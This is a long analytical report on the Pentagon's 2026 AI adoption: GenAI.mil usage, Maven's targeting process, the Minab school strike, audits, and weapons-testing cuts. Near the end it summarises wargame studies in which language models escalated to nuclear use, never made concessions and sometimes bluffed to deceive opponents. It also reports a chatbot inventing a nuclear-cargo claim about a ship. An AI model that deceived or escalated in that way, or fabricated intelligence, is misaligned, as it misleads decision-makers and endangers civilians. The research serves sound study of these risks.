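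A "user" in these counts seems to be anyone who has ever tried the portal. Mazol said in September that 1.7 million of the department's three million people (about 57%) "have used" GenAI.mil, and that about half a million of them (about 17% of the department) seemed to use it nearly every day. The 1.7 million would include someone who used it once in January and never came back, so the total can't fall even if people lose interest.

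Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, called the June total "daily users", which can't be right if Mazol's figures are. Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, attributed that weekly count to a senior Pentagon official. It exceeds Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the portal, so the two figures can't both be current counts of people. Mazol may have been repeating the July total, or the weekly figure may count visits instead of people.

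The half-million regular users are the best evidence for Stanley here. That is more than six times the number of people who used any generative AI in the department at the start of 2025, and too many for the tool to be called a pilot.

It is harder to find out what staff get from GenAI.mil. Hale reported that officials boasted of using it to write reports to Congress. By April, according to a senior official, staff had built 100,000 agents with it, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out a task in several steps. That total doesn't show how much the agents are used, since one built in a training class and never opened again would count the same as one that sorts invoices every morning.

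### ChatGPT, Grok and the four-hour task

On 31 August the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, which until then had offered Google's Gemini. Both are cleared for Impact Level 5, the highest authorisation for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon expects staff to use ChatGPT for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person familiar with OpenAI's work cited filling out travel forms as an example.

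ChatGPT reached the Pentagon's GenAI.mil nearly eight weeks later than OpenAI had expected. In June the company had said it would arrive in "early July", as Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*. It first needed months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. Hegseth has told the department to field new models within 30 days of their public release, and the delay alone was longer than that. The first version offered chat, files, projects and custom versions of ChatGPT, with other features to follow.

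Two officials who spoke anonymously to Vincent in September had very different experiences of the portal. One uses it for "anything I can" and has told staff to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in, to force them to learn "a different skill". This is a reasonable way to get reluctant staff started, but it also makes the usage figures less informative. An analyst who writes a memo, pastes it into GenAI.mil and ignores the answer has followed the rule and counts as a user. If many managers set similar rules, Hegseth's plan to fund tools partly according to their use will favor the tools that managers made compulsory.

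The other official reports doing in 20 minutes at home with Claude what takes four hours on government systems. This twelvefold difference is one person's impression, and people tend to remember the tasks on which a favourite tool did best. But GenAI.mil isn't connected to the inbox or other software, which could explain much of the gap.

Suppose an official has 40 emails to answer. A tool with access to the inbox can read them all and leave 40 drafts to check. Without that access, the official also has to copy each email into a chat window and each reply back. That makes 80 transfers, and a better model would not shorten that work by much.

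The same official complained of being unable to build agents, although others had built 100,000 of them and members of the GenAI.mil task force were teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build them in July. Access may vary between offices, or the official may have meant agents that can act in other software. The official also warned the department "not [to] oversell where we are in the AI journey", two months before Stanley announced that the department had moved beyond prototypes.

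Stanley said in September that AI was "getting put into everything" and that this scared him, because neither the Pentagon nor industry had enough computing capacity. He wanted to match the size of each model to its task so that it would cost less to run. Mazol planned to extend frontier models to the secret and top secret networks and to special access programmes, which have even tighter limits. GenAI.mil is established for unclassified text, but the department still has to connect it to much of the software that people use all day.

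### What the auditors checked

On 3 September the Pentagon announced that the War Data Platform had received an unmodified "SOC-1 Type 2" opinion on its financial controls, according to Newsroom America. SOC (System and Organization Controls) is a set of standards that accountants use to examine organisations that process data for others. A SOC 1 report covers only the controls that could affect a customer's financial statements. For Type 2, the auditor judges whether those controls were well designed and tests whether they worked over a period, usually of several months. "Unmodified" means that the auditor did not have to qualify the conclusion.

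If Navy accountants used the platform to match payments with contracts, one control might log every change to a payment record and allow only certain staff to make changes. The auditor would sample changes from the whole period and check that an authorised person had made each one.

The opinion is decent evidence that this part of the platform is past the prototype stage, since a trial of a few weeks would not leave enough records to test. But it covers only financial controls. The auditor did not have to assess whether AI tools give good answers from the platform's data, or whether a commander would find those answers useful. The opinion is also not a clean audit of the Pentagon's own accounts, which the department hopes to achieve by 2028.

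### How Maven proposes a target

Mazol said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. He attributed the rise to the war, when "everybody" wanted access, and said the Pentagon was extending Maven to all the commands and the National Guard Bureau. Maven also has uses unrelated to targeting, such as the Alaska National Guard's response to storms in November 2025.

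Its main job, though, is to shorten the path from a sensor to a strike. In March Stanley described the process at a Palantir conference, and Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, set out his account along with other details. Take an imaginary missile launcher that an enemy has parked under a road bridge:

1. Maven collects radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data from the area.
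2. Image-recognition software marks a shape beside the bridge that looks like a launcher. Developers trained this software on large amounts of drone video and other imagery.
3. Maven puts the possible launcher on a shared map of the battlefield.
4. An officer asks for targets of a certain kind, such as missile batteries. A language model helps to list them and rank them by importance.
5. Maven finds the friendly unit in the best position to attack. It proposes a course of action, including a direction of attack and the weapons to use.
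6. Officers review the target, and a commander decides whether to order the strike.
7. After the strike, Maven uses damage reports to produce a new list of targets within minutes.

Image recognition can go wrong in the second step. According to 2024 Pentagon figures reported by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects with about 60 percent accuracy, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, though the software may well have improved since. An error at this step would, for example, mark a lorry on the map as a launcher. An error in the databases that feed Maven is more dangerous in some ways, because the system can find the right building and still misinform an officer about what is inside.

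Reports disagree about how much the language model does. When the war began, that model was Claude, which was later replaced. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A New York Times story in the Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, reports that Claude worked with Maven but did not directly create targets. Both descriptions could be accurate if sensors and databases supplied the candidate targets and Claude sorted and ranked them.

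People choose what kind of target to look for, review the results, pick an option and give the order. Under American targeting doctrine, the commander must distinguish military objects from civilian ones. According to The Decoder, a separate check on the accuracy of the intelligence, called target vetting, is optional.

Human review may become less careful as the software gets faster. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, told a newspaper that approval "could end up just being a mere formality". She was concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to go along with a machine's recommendation. For example, an officer who has seen 200 sound recommendations in a shift may not check the next one closely.

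### 13,000 targets in 38 days

Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026. Stanley has said repeatedly that Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in the campaign's first 38 days. He told the September conference, "That's using AI at scale", and called the result "magic on the battlefield", according to Harper. The White House had published nearly the same total on 8 April.

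The average was about 342 targets a day, or roughly one every four minutes. In the first 24 hours, American forces hit more than 1,000, an average of one every 86 seconds.

Officers may have had more than four minutes for each target, because many of them work in parallel and planners prepare some lists long before a war. If every target needed half an hour of one person's attention, 342 targets would take 171 hours, or a day's work for about 22 people on eight-hour shifts. The thousand targets on the first day would have needed more than 60 people. A large headquarters could manage that if it had planned for it. The half-hour is an assumption, and officials have not disclosed how long reviewers spent on each target.

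Stanley's figure is a count of targets struck, so it can't be used to work out Maven's accuracy. If the military correctly identified 99 percent of the 13,000 targets, 130 were misidentified. At 99.9 percent, there would still be 13 mistakes, any of which might be a hospital. The White House claimed that all the targets were legitimate, while the New York Times and other news organisations reported the visible destruction of civilian sites.

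AI's share of the work is just as hard to establish. The White House listed more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. American intelligence may have had a factory's coordinates for years, in which case Maven may have done little more than put it on a list and choose an aircraft. Maven may have contributed much more to striking a mobile launcher that a drone spotted that morning. Yet each counts as one target that Maven "helped" to strike. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy in Focus, says that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes, but "supported" is just as imprecise.

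The figure does establish that commanders depended on Maven. Stanley said, in remarks that GovCIO Media reported, that they used it extensively to plan and carry out a major war. They could hardly have treated it as an experiment while doing so. On this evidence, his claim about prototypes is correct for Maven.

Other wartime AI was more improvised. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, said that "necessity had been the mother of invention" in getting machine-learning tools into combat, and that one AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). Aircraft saved would be a better measure of success than targets struck, but Conley is judging a tool that his own service chose to use.

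Transportation Command, which moves the military's troops and supplies, was still making prototypes in the middle of the war. Vincent (2026) reported in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that technical experts sat beside the command's operators and built dozens of trial apps. Building software beside its users is sensible, and it fits Stanley's assessment in September that the Pentagon was "really good" at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting its data back through logistics and procurement to the earliest suppliers. He wanted to know what the department should be doing now to prepare for a fight of 90, 120 or 180 days.

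That weakness matters for the promise of "decisive military superiority". By July Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs the war as head of US Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was "mostly exhausted". Yet O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A very high rate of strikes can fall far short of superiority, though Maven isn't to blame for that, since its job is to find targets and commanders have to decide whether striking them will win the war.

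### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most of the victims were children. Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to 182, the figure Iranian state media reported. A UN fact-finding mission put the number at 157.

*Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (OPB, 2026) quotes an official who said a preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault for the strike. The administration has not accepted responsibility. Trump said in March that he thought Iran had done it, and more recently that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT, and an official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and needed further examination.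 The Pentagon had not released the findings as of 26 November.

Much of what outsiders know about the cause therefore comes from officials who spoke to reporters. They said that long before anyone entered the site into Maven, American databases listed the compound as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. By 2017 builders seem to have finished the walls and separate entrances that divided the school from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

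An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. But nobody had connected the tool to the official target database, so the note never reached the people who planned the strike. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Officers reviewed the building several times without correcting the record.

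Planners then entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarised a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the unreleased review. The officials said that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven too much and expected it to flag old or contradictory records. It was unclear why they expected this. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours, and the demand for an overwhelming first day left less time for extra checks.

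The teams responsible for preventing civilian deaths were also too small to help. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and the whole department had fewer than 20 people doing this work. None of them looked at the Minab site before the launch.

Several people say AI was not to blame for the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who made that case in March, when officials also told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

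These statements are compatible with what the officials told Bloomberg. People mislabelled the school, failed to share the note and approved the strike. Maven reportedly carried the false label quickly to a commander, in a form that some users thought had been checked more thoroughly than it had. This could have happened without the AI malfunctioning.

It is reasonably well established that the site passed through Maven. The claim that too much trust in Maven was the deciding factor in the strike is still an allegation, but a serious one because it comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's own review. A slower staff using the same database might also have struck the school, since earlier reviewers had missed the error without Maven, but they would have had more time to look at a recent photograph.

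After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies. The change suggests that Maven could have checked for these problems before the war if somebody had asked for it. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI tools lack features for preventing civilian harm because militaries rarely ask for them. In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing procedures can make the same errors faster.

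Jack Shanahan, the founding director of the Joint AI Center and a former head of Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said the targeting career field had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people for it. If he is right, the Pentagon gave a much faster tool to a profession that had already lost many of the people who knew how to check the tool's results.

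### Syria, Somalia and a Chinese ship

Maven was used in combat years before the Iran war. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a strike in Syria in October 2019, drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, when Maven's image recognition detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack.

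The strike killed two men. A third, Barakat, lost an arm, and said the three were labourers going home from an olive press. The American military rejected his claim of civilian harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If Manson's account is right, AI was more directly involved here than at Minab, because Maven drew attention to the vehicle. But the commander judged the people inside to be a threat, and Barakat and the military disagree about whether they were.

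Shabibi also examined Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. The Intercept published the same investigation under the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The headline is accurate about the timing, but the timing is weak evidence that AI caused the rise. The military keeps the number of AI-assisted strikes secret, and the first Trump administration had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, which could have raised the death toll without any AI. The finding is more useful as a challenge to the claim that Maven made targeting safer, because supporters of that claim have not produced evidence for it.

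Torpey reported that American forces came close to boarding a Chinese-flagged vessel in the Middle East after a chatbot used by a special operations analyst invented a claim about its cargo. The chatbot said the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. This is the clearest case of AI introducing an error itself, since the false information at Minab was already in a government database. A human check apparently stopped the error in time, but relying on such checks is risky when a mistake could lead to a confrontation with a Chinese crew.

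### The rule on human judgment

The Pentagon's main rule on AI and force is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The people who authorise or operate such weapons must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Congress dealt with waivers of the directive in the authorisation act of December 2025, so the directive was still in force then. It is unclear whether Hegseth has changed it since.

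The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Many new designs need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Emil Michael holds one of the posts involved in the development review, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised ones that protect a ship or base from sudden attack. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles has to fire within seconds, so "appropriate" judgment there may mean that a sailor switches the gun on and watches it.

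The directive contains no general requirement that a person approve each shot, though people often summarise it as keeping "a human in the loop". Andrew Mapes, Stanley's deputy, described a stricter practice than the directive requires when he stressed the human in the loop in April.

Maven mostly falls outside this rule because it recommends targets but does not fire weapons. People chose the target that the Tomahawks struck at Minab. If Petraeus is right that a person made the final decision, the strike probably met the directive's requirement for human judgment, even though that judgment relied on a label that was years out of date.

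A more relevant standard is the law of war, which requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The UN mission concluded that the United States had failed to do this at Minab and that the failure "went beyond mere negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. The Defense Department declined to comment on the UN report, and a senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States "does not target civilians".

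*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* also calls for a pause, an independent audit and a public account whenever an AI-assisted strike does grave harm to civilians. The audit and public account seem easy to defend, especially when the Pentagon has withheld its findings on Minab for months. The pause would be harder to defend because Maven has replaced several of the systems officers used before it, so a commander who had to switch it off during a war might have little to go back to.

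## Audits, tests and simulations

Commanders relied on Maven in the Iran war, but that doesn't show it works well, since people can rely heavily on a mediocre tool. Stanley's promise of "decisive" superiority would be easier to judge with independent measurements of how well his office's systems work. Auditors, weapons testers and academics have studied military AI, but most have not examined the performance of Maven or GenAI.mil.

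### Lessons from buying Maven

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), its staff examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, read 44 contracts and agreements, and interviewed the officials responsible. Four of the purchases were the Pentagon's:

- Maven, as the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) used it
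- NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot
- Cyclops, an Army targeting system for a new infantry vehicle
- Project Linchpin, the Army's attempt to build shared infrastructure for AI

NGA officials told the auditors that the Pentagon had first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. The officials later found that they couldn't hold companies to their weekly deliverables. If a contract asks only for "better vehicle detection", a company can deliver a tiny improvement and still expect full payment. A buyer that instead asks for software that finds 90 percent of the trucks in a particular set of images can test the software and refuse to pay if it fails.

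By the time of GAO's audit, Maven officials were adding performance requirements before they awarded follow-on contracts. They had also used small contracts to try out several companies' software before committing to larger purchases. This supports Stanley's account of a programme that has outgrown its experimental stage. But GAO reported what Maven's managers had learned about buying software, and did not test the software itself.

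A working tool can also be too expensive to use widely. The Army rejected proposals for the infantry vehicle's AI that included licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. It then began looking for something cheaper.

GAO mainly criticized all four agencies for not systematically recording what they had learned from buying AI. Officials said they had each had to work out how to do it on their own. The Pentagon agreed to GAO's recommendation to require staff to collect and share these lessons. GAO also thought it was too soon to know which ways of buying AI would work best, and warned that its 13 cases could not represent all federal purchases. The newest contract in the sample dates from February 2025, ten months before GenAI.mil opened.

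### A classified verdict on Maven

The Pentagon's inspector general has come closer to answering the question about performance. In September 2024, the office announced that it and NGA's inspector general would jointly evaluate how effectively NGA had integrated Maven into its intelligence work and delivered the technology to the rest of the department (DoD OIG, *Project Announcement*, 2024).

The evaluators finished DoW OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* on 10 February 2026, eighteen days before the war with Iran began. The report is classified, and DoD OIG (2026) offers no redacted version. The public entry lists one recommendation, which is still open. Its text is also classified, so it might concern anything from a missing form to a serious flaw in the system. The evaluation covered NGA's work on Maven before Feinberg moved responsibility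 for Maven Smart System to the CDAO in March.

In June the inspector general began checking on unfinished recommendations from five earlier evaluations, according to DoW OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026). The five include the Maven evaluation and the November 2024 evaluation of the CDAO. Smith (2024) reported in *CDAO AI Implementation Plan Called Into Question by DOD OIG* that the CDAO evaluation found delays in the office's planning for AI. At the time, the CDAO had completed one of the two actions the inspector general recommended and had agreed to the other or proposed a way to do it. The evaluation's inclusion in the follow-up suggests that the second action was still unfinished 19 months later.

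The inspector general also audited Advana, the data platform that Feinberg split up in January. The CDAO had failed to set up several required controls on the connections between Advana and the 437 systems that supply its data, MeriTalk reported, and the auditors considered this a security and operational risk. Such controls typically check that data arrives complete and unaltered. If a supply system sends 10,000 records and only 9,990 arrive, someone should be warned before a commander uses an incorrect missile count in planning.

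The War Data Platform, Advana's successor, received a clean audit opinion in September. That opinion doesn't establish that the office has fixed all the connections, because many of them carry data unrelated to financial statements.

### The office that tests weapons

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in tests or in combat. The director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. The military services run most of the tests, while DOT&E approves their plans, monitors the testing and publishes its own judgment of the results.

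Developmental tests mostly check whether engineers have built what they promised. In later operational tests, ordinary troops use the system under conditions as close to combat as the testers can manage. Image-recognition software that finds 95 percent of tanks in a laboratory might pass a developmental test but fail an operational one if dust covers the camera, the enemy jams the data link, and a tired sergeant can't tell which alerts matter.

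On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate redundant functions and any that the law did not require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts that month, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. A letter from members of the armed services committees, which the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published, also cites GAO but puts the starting figure at 126. The initial cut was therefore either 66 or 76 percent, depending on the starting figure.

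The remaining staff told GAO that they had to oversee more programmes, including some in fields they didn't know well. They lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract, and they had less space for classified work. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. The reasons for removal ranged from cancellations and mergers to decisions that oversight was no longer necessary, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

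The gap matters most for systems the Pentagon wants quickly. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million to expand its oversight of the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for prototypes and new equipment. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such efforts. Some staff feared the services might choose this route partly to avoid tests.

GAO's evidence about the consequences of the cuts comes largely from staff who lost colleagues and had reason to be unhappy. GAO did not identify a faulty weapon that reached troops because of the cuts. But the staff worried mainly about flaws that nobody would document, which would be hard to find in an audit a year later.

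The Pentagon gave GAO technical comments on a draft but published no rebuttal. Hegseth's original memo had predicted savings of more than $300 million a year. In August the lawmakers complained that they still had not seen the analysis behind the cuts. Carroll Quade, who was performing the director's duties, was more positive in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), writing that the office had reset its priorities, worked more closely with the services to speed up delivery, and kept its independence.

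### What the testers know about AI

Quade's March report gives discouraging figures for military technology in general. DOT&E had enough evidence to judge the operational effectiveness of 11 systems in fiscal 2025 and found four effective. Over the previous nine years, it had found 89 of 167 effective, or 53 percent.

But with only eleven systems, four or fewer would pass in about one year out of five even if each still had a 53 percent chance of passing. The systems also differ from year to year, so the figures are weak evidence of a decline and no evidence about AI in particular. They are a better reason to be careful with the word "fielded", because the Pentagon often fields equipment that falls short in realistic tests.

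The report's department-wide chapters cover the F-35 fighter, medical records and an older command system, but neither Maven nor GenAI.mil. No public operational test of either appears to exist. Palantir, the model companies and the military have surely run their own tests, and some results may be secret. But outsiders can't look up how often Maven proposes a wrong target in 2026 or how often officers notice the error. The Pentagon's accuracy figures for Maven date from 2024.

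DOT&E, the Pentagon's main independent tester, completed a report for Congress on testing whether AI systems can survive attack. The office wrote in *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its annual report, that it needs staff with expertise in software integration and data analytics to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. It also planned to study where recent job cuts had left gaps, while the Pentagon was speeding up its adoption of AI.

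The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that methods for assessing AI are still emerging and that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI systems. Testers can open and close an aircraft's landing gear thousands of times, but they can't try every sentence an officer might type into a chatbot. Hegseth also wants new models within 30 days of their release, and a test result for one model may not hold for the next.

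DOT&E already tests targeting software through a programme that supplies the military with software for choosing weapons and estimating harm to nearby civilians. In fiscal 2025 the programme's staff studied what happens when a munition explodes beneath a two-storey building, and used data from the experiments to improve the estimates.

Testers could do something similar for Maven without live strikes. They could collect several hundred sites whose present use they know, including some former military buildings that are now schools or clinics, and give officers the same old records and new photographs they would have in a war. They could then count how many of these buildings officers noticed had changed use, with Maven and without it. The results would address the allegation about Minab much more directly than any count of users or strikes.

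DOT&E's published reports have also become harder for the public to find. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to POGO, a watchdog group that has republished them. The Pentagon called this "a proactive measure" for operational security. The files were still on the site in mid-August for anyone who knew their addresses, so removing the links probably hindered the public more than foreign intelligence services.

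### Frontier models in a nuclear crisis

Official testers were short of staff, but academics could test the commercial models cheaply. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, wanted to observe how AI would behave in a nuclear crisis rather than theorise about it. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns.

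On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose what it would actually do, which could differ, so a model could bluff. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Some games had a deadline. The simulation also occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more severe one, to imitate accidents in real crises.

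At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models never chose any of the eight concessions available to them, which ranged from a minor one to surrender. When they de-escalated, they only reduced the level of violence. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance.

The models played well in some respects. They reasoned about what their opponents believed, built up credibility and sometimes used it to deceive them. Their behaviour depended on the set-up. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline but became far more aggressive when it had to win by a certain turn.

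*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) had earlier reported a similar result. Five older models ran eight imaginary countries, and all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Payne's games, which used newer models, make this hard to dismiss as a defect of primitive chatbots, though by November 2026 his models were also well behind the best ones.

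One objection to Payne's simulations is that nobody proposes to let a chatbot run a nuclear war by itself. The simulations had no generals to argue with the models, no voters and no real cities at risk, and the models may have responded to the exercise as a game. A real president would have advisers and a strong fear of being the first to use nuclear weapons since 1945. Payne argues that such simulations are useful for strategy only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning.

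*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts. The experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and the models then simulated the same teams. The models broadly agreed with the experts but chose different individual actions, and they could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices, which casts doubt on using it to imitate a group of people.

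The Pentagon could also object that Payne did not test the military-tuned models it uses for some of its systems. Tuning might make a model more cautious, or more willing to recommend force, since Hegseth has complained about models that refuse to fight. No public crisis experiment has tested the tuned versions, so the objection weakens Payne's evidence about the Pentagon's systems but doesn't show that they are safer.

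His results are still relevant to planning tools. Suppose a staff officer asks an AI agent for five responses to an attack on a ship. If the agent never proposes a concession, all five will be military, and the commander will choose among them without knowing what is missing. A human would make the final decision, in line with the Pentagon's rule on human judgment, but the model would already have narrowed the options. This is a reason to test Agent Network, a priority project meant to help plan campaigns, for the options it omits as well as those it recommends.

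### How people weigh a machine's advice

Putting a person in charge helps only if that person can tell good advice from bad. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who criticised the CDAO's move, tested this with Lauren Kahn in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After making an initial choice, some participants received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer.

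People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a lot. If soldiers behave the same way, a short training course could make matters worse by turning distrust into overconfidence. That would be a problem for a portal that has introduced well over a million people to AI in less than a year.

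But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Officers have training and know the consequences of a mistake. They also work under time pressure and see the same system succeed day after day, which may make them more trusting than Horowitz and Kahn's volunteers. The experiment is a reason to measure how Maven's users behave, but it can't replace that measurement.

*DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a Department of Defense guidebook for developmental testing, lists "calibrated trust" among the things to test. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system about as much as its accuracy justifies.

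Testers need to study the person and the machine together, as a made-up example illustrates. Software marks 1,000 vehicles as missile launchers and is right about 900 of them. An officer who accepts everything will approve 100 false targets. A more careful officer catches half of the errors but wrongly rejects 5 percent of the real launchers. That officer approves 50 false targets and misses 45 real ones, making 95 mistakes in total.

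The careful officer barely reduces the total number of mistakes but halves the number of innocent vehicles on the target list. The software is 90 percent accurate whether or not the officer is careful, so testing it alone would not reveal this difference. Nor would surveys, which DOT&E says are often the only way to study operators' workload and frustration, and the careful officer might well report a worse experience.

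There appears to be no public experiment in which military officers review Maven's recommendations, some of them deliberately wrong, under wartime pressure. Without one, officials' claim that Central Command staff trusted Maven too much is hard to prove or refute.

### Is it riskier to wait?

Hegseth answers calls for more testing by arguing that delay is dangerous too. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that he has argued for accepting more risk in acquisition to reduce risk in operations. If a tool that detects incoming drones is ready but spends a year in tests, troops will face drones without it that year, and even an imperfect detector may save many of their lives. For the same reason, the Pentagon funded Maven before writing down its requirements, and every combatant command now uses it.

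The argument is convincing for much of what Stanley's office distributes. If GenAI.mil writes a poor travel memo, someone can correct it, and a year of operational testing would be absurd. The argument is less convincing for target selection, where the people at risk from an error may be children in another country. Speed also reduces operational risk only if the tool works, which a test would establish.

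Testing can happen throughout development rather than as one long delay at the end. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations on weapons testing, including involving testers earlier and testing in repeated rounds with advice from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026, according to the lawmakers' letter, the Pentagon and the services had not addressed any of the recommendations. A need for speed doesn't easily explain this, because GAO was recommending a faster way to test.

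Better tests of Maven would not establish "decisive military superiority", because superiority also depends on the opponent. Testers would need to pit American forces using AI against a realistic version of a rival's forces using their own, such as China's. DOT&E warns that leading rivals are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can build validated models of them. A classified exercise may have attempted this comparison, but no public test has.
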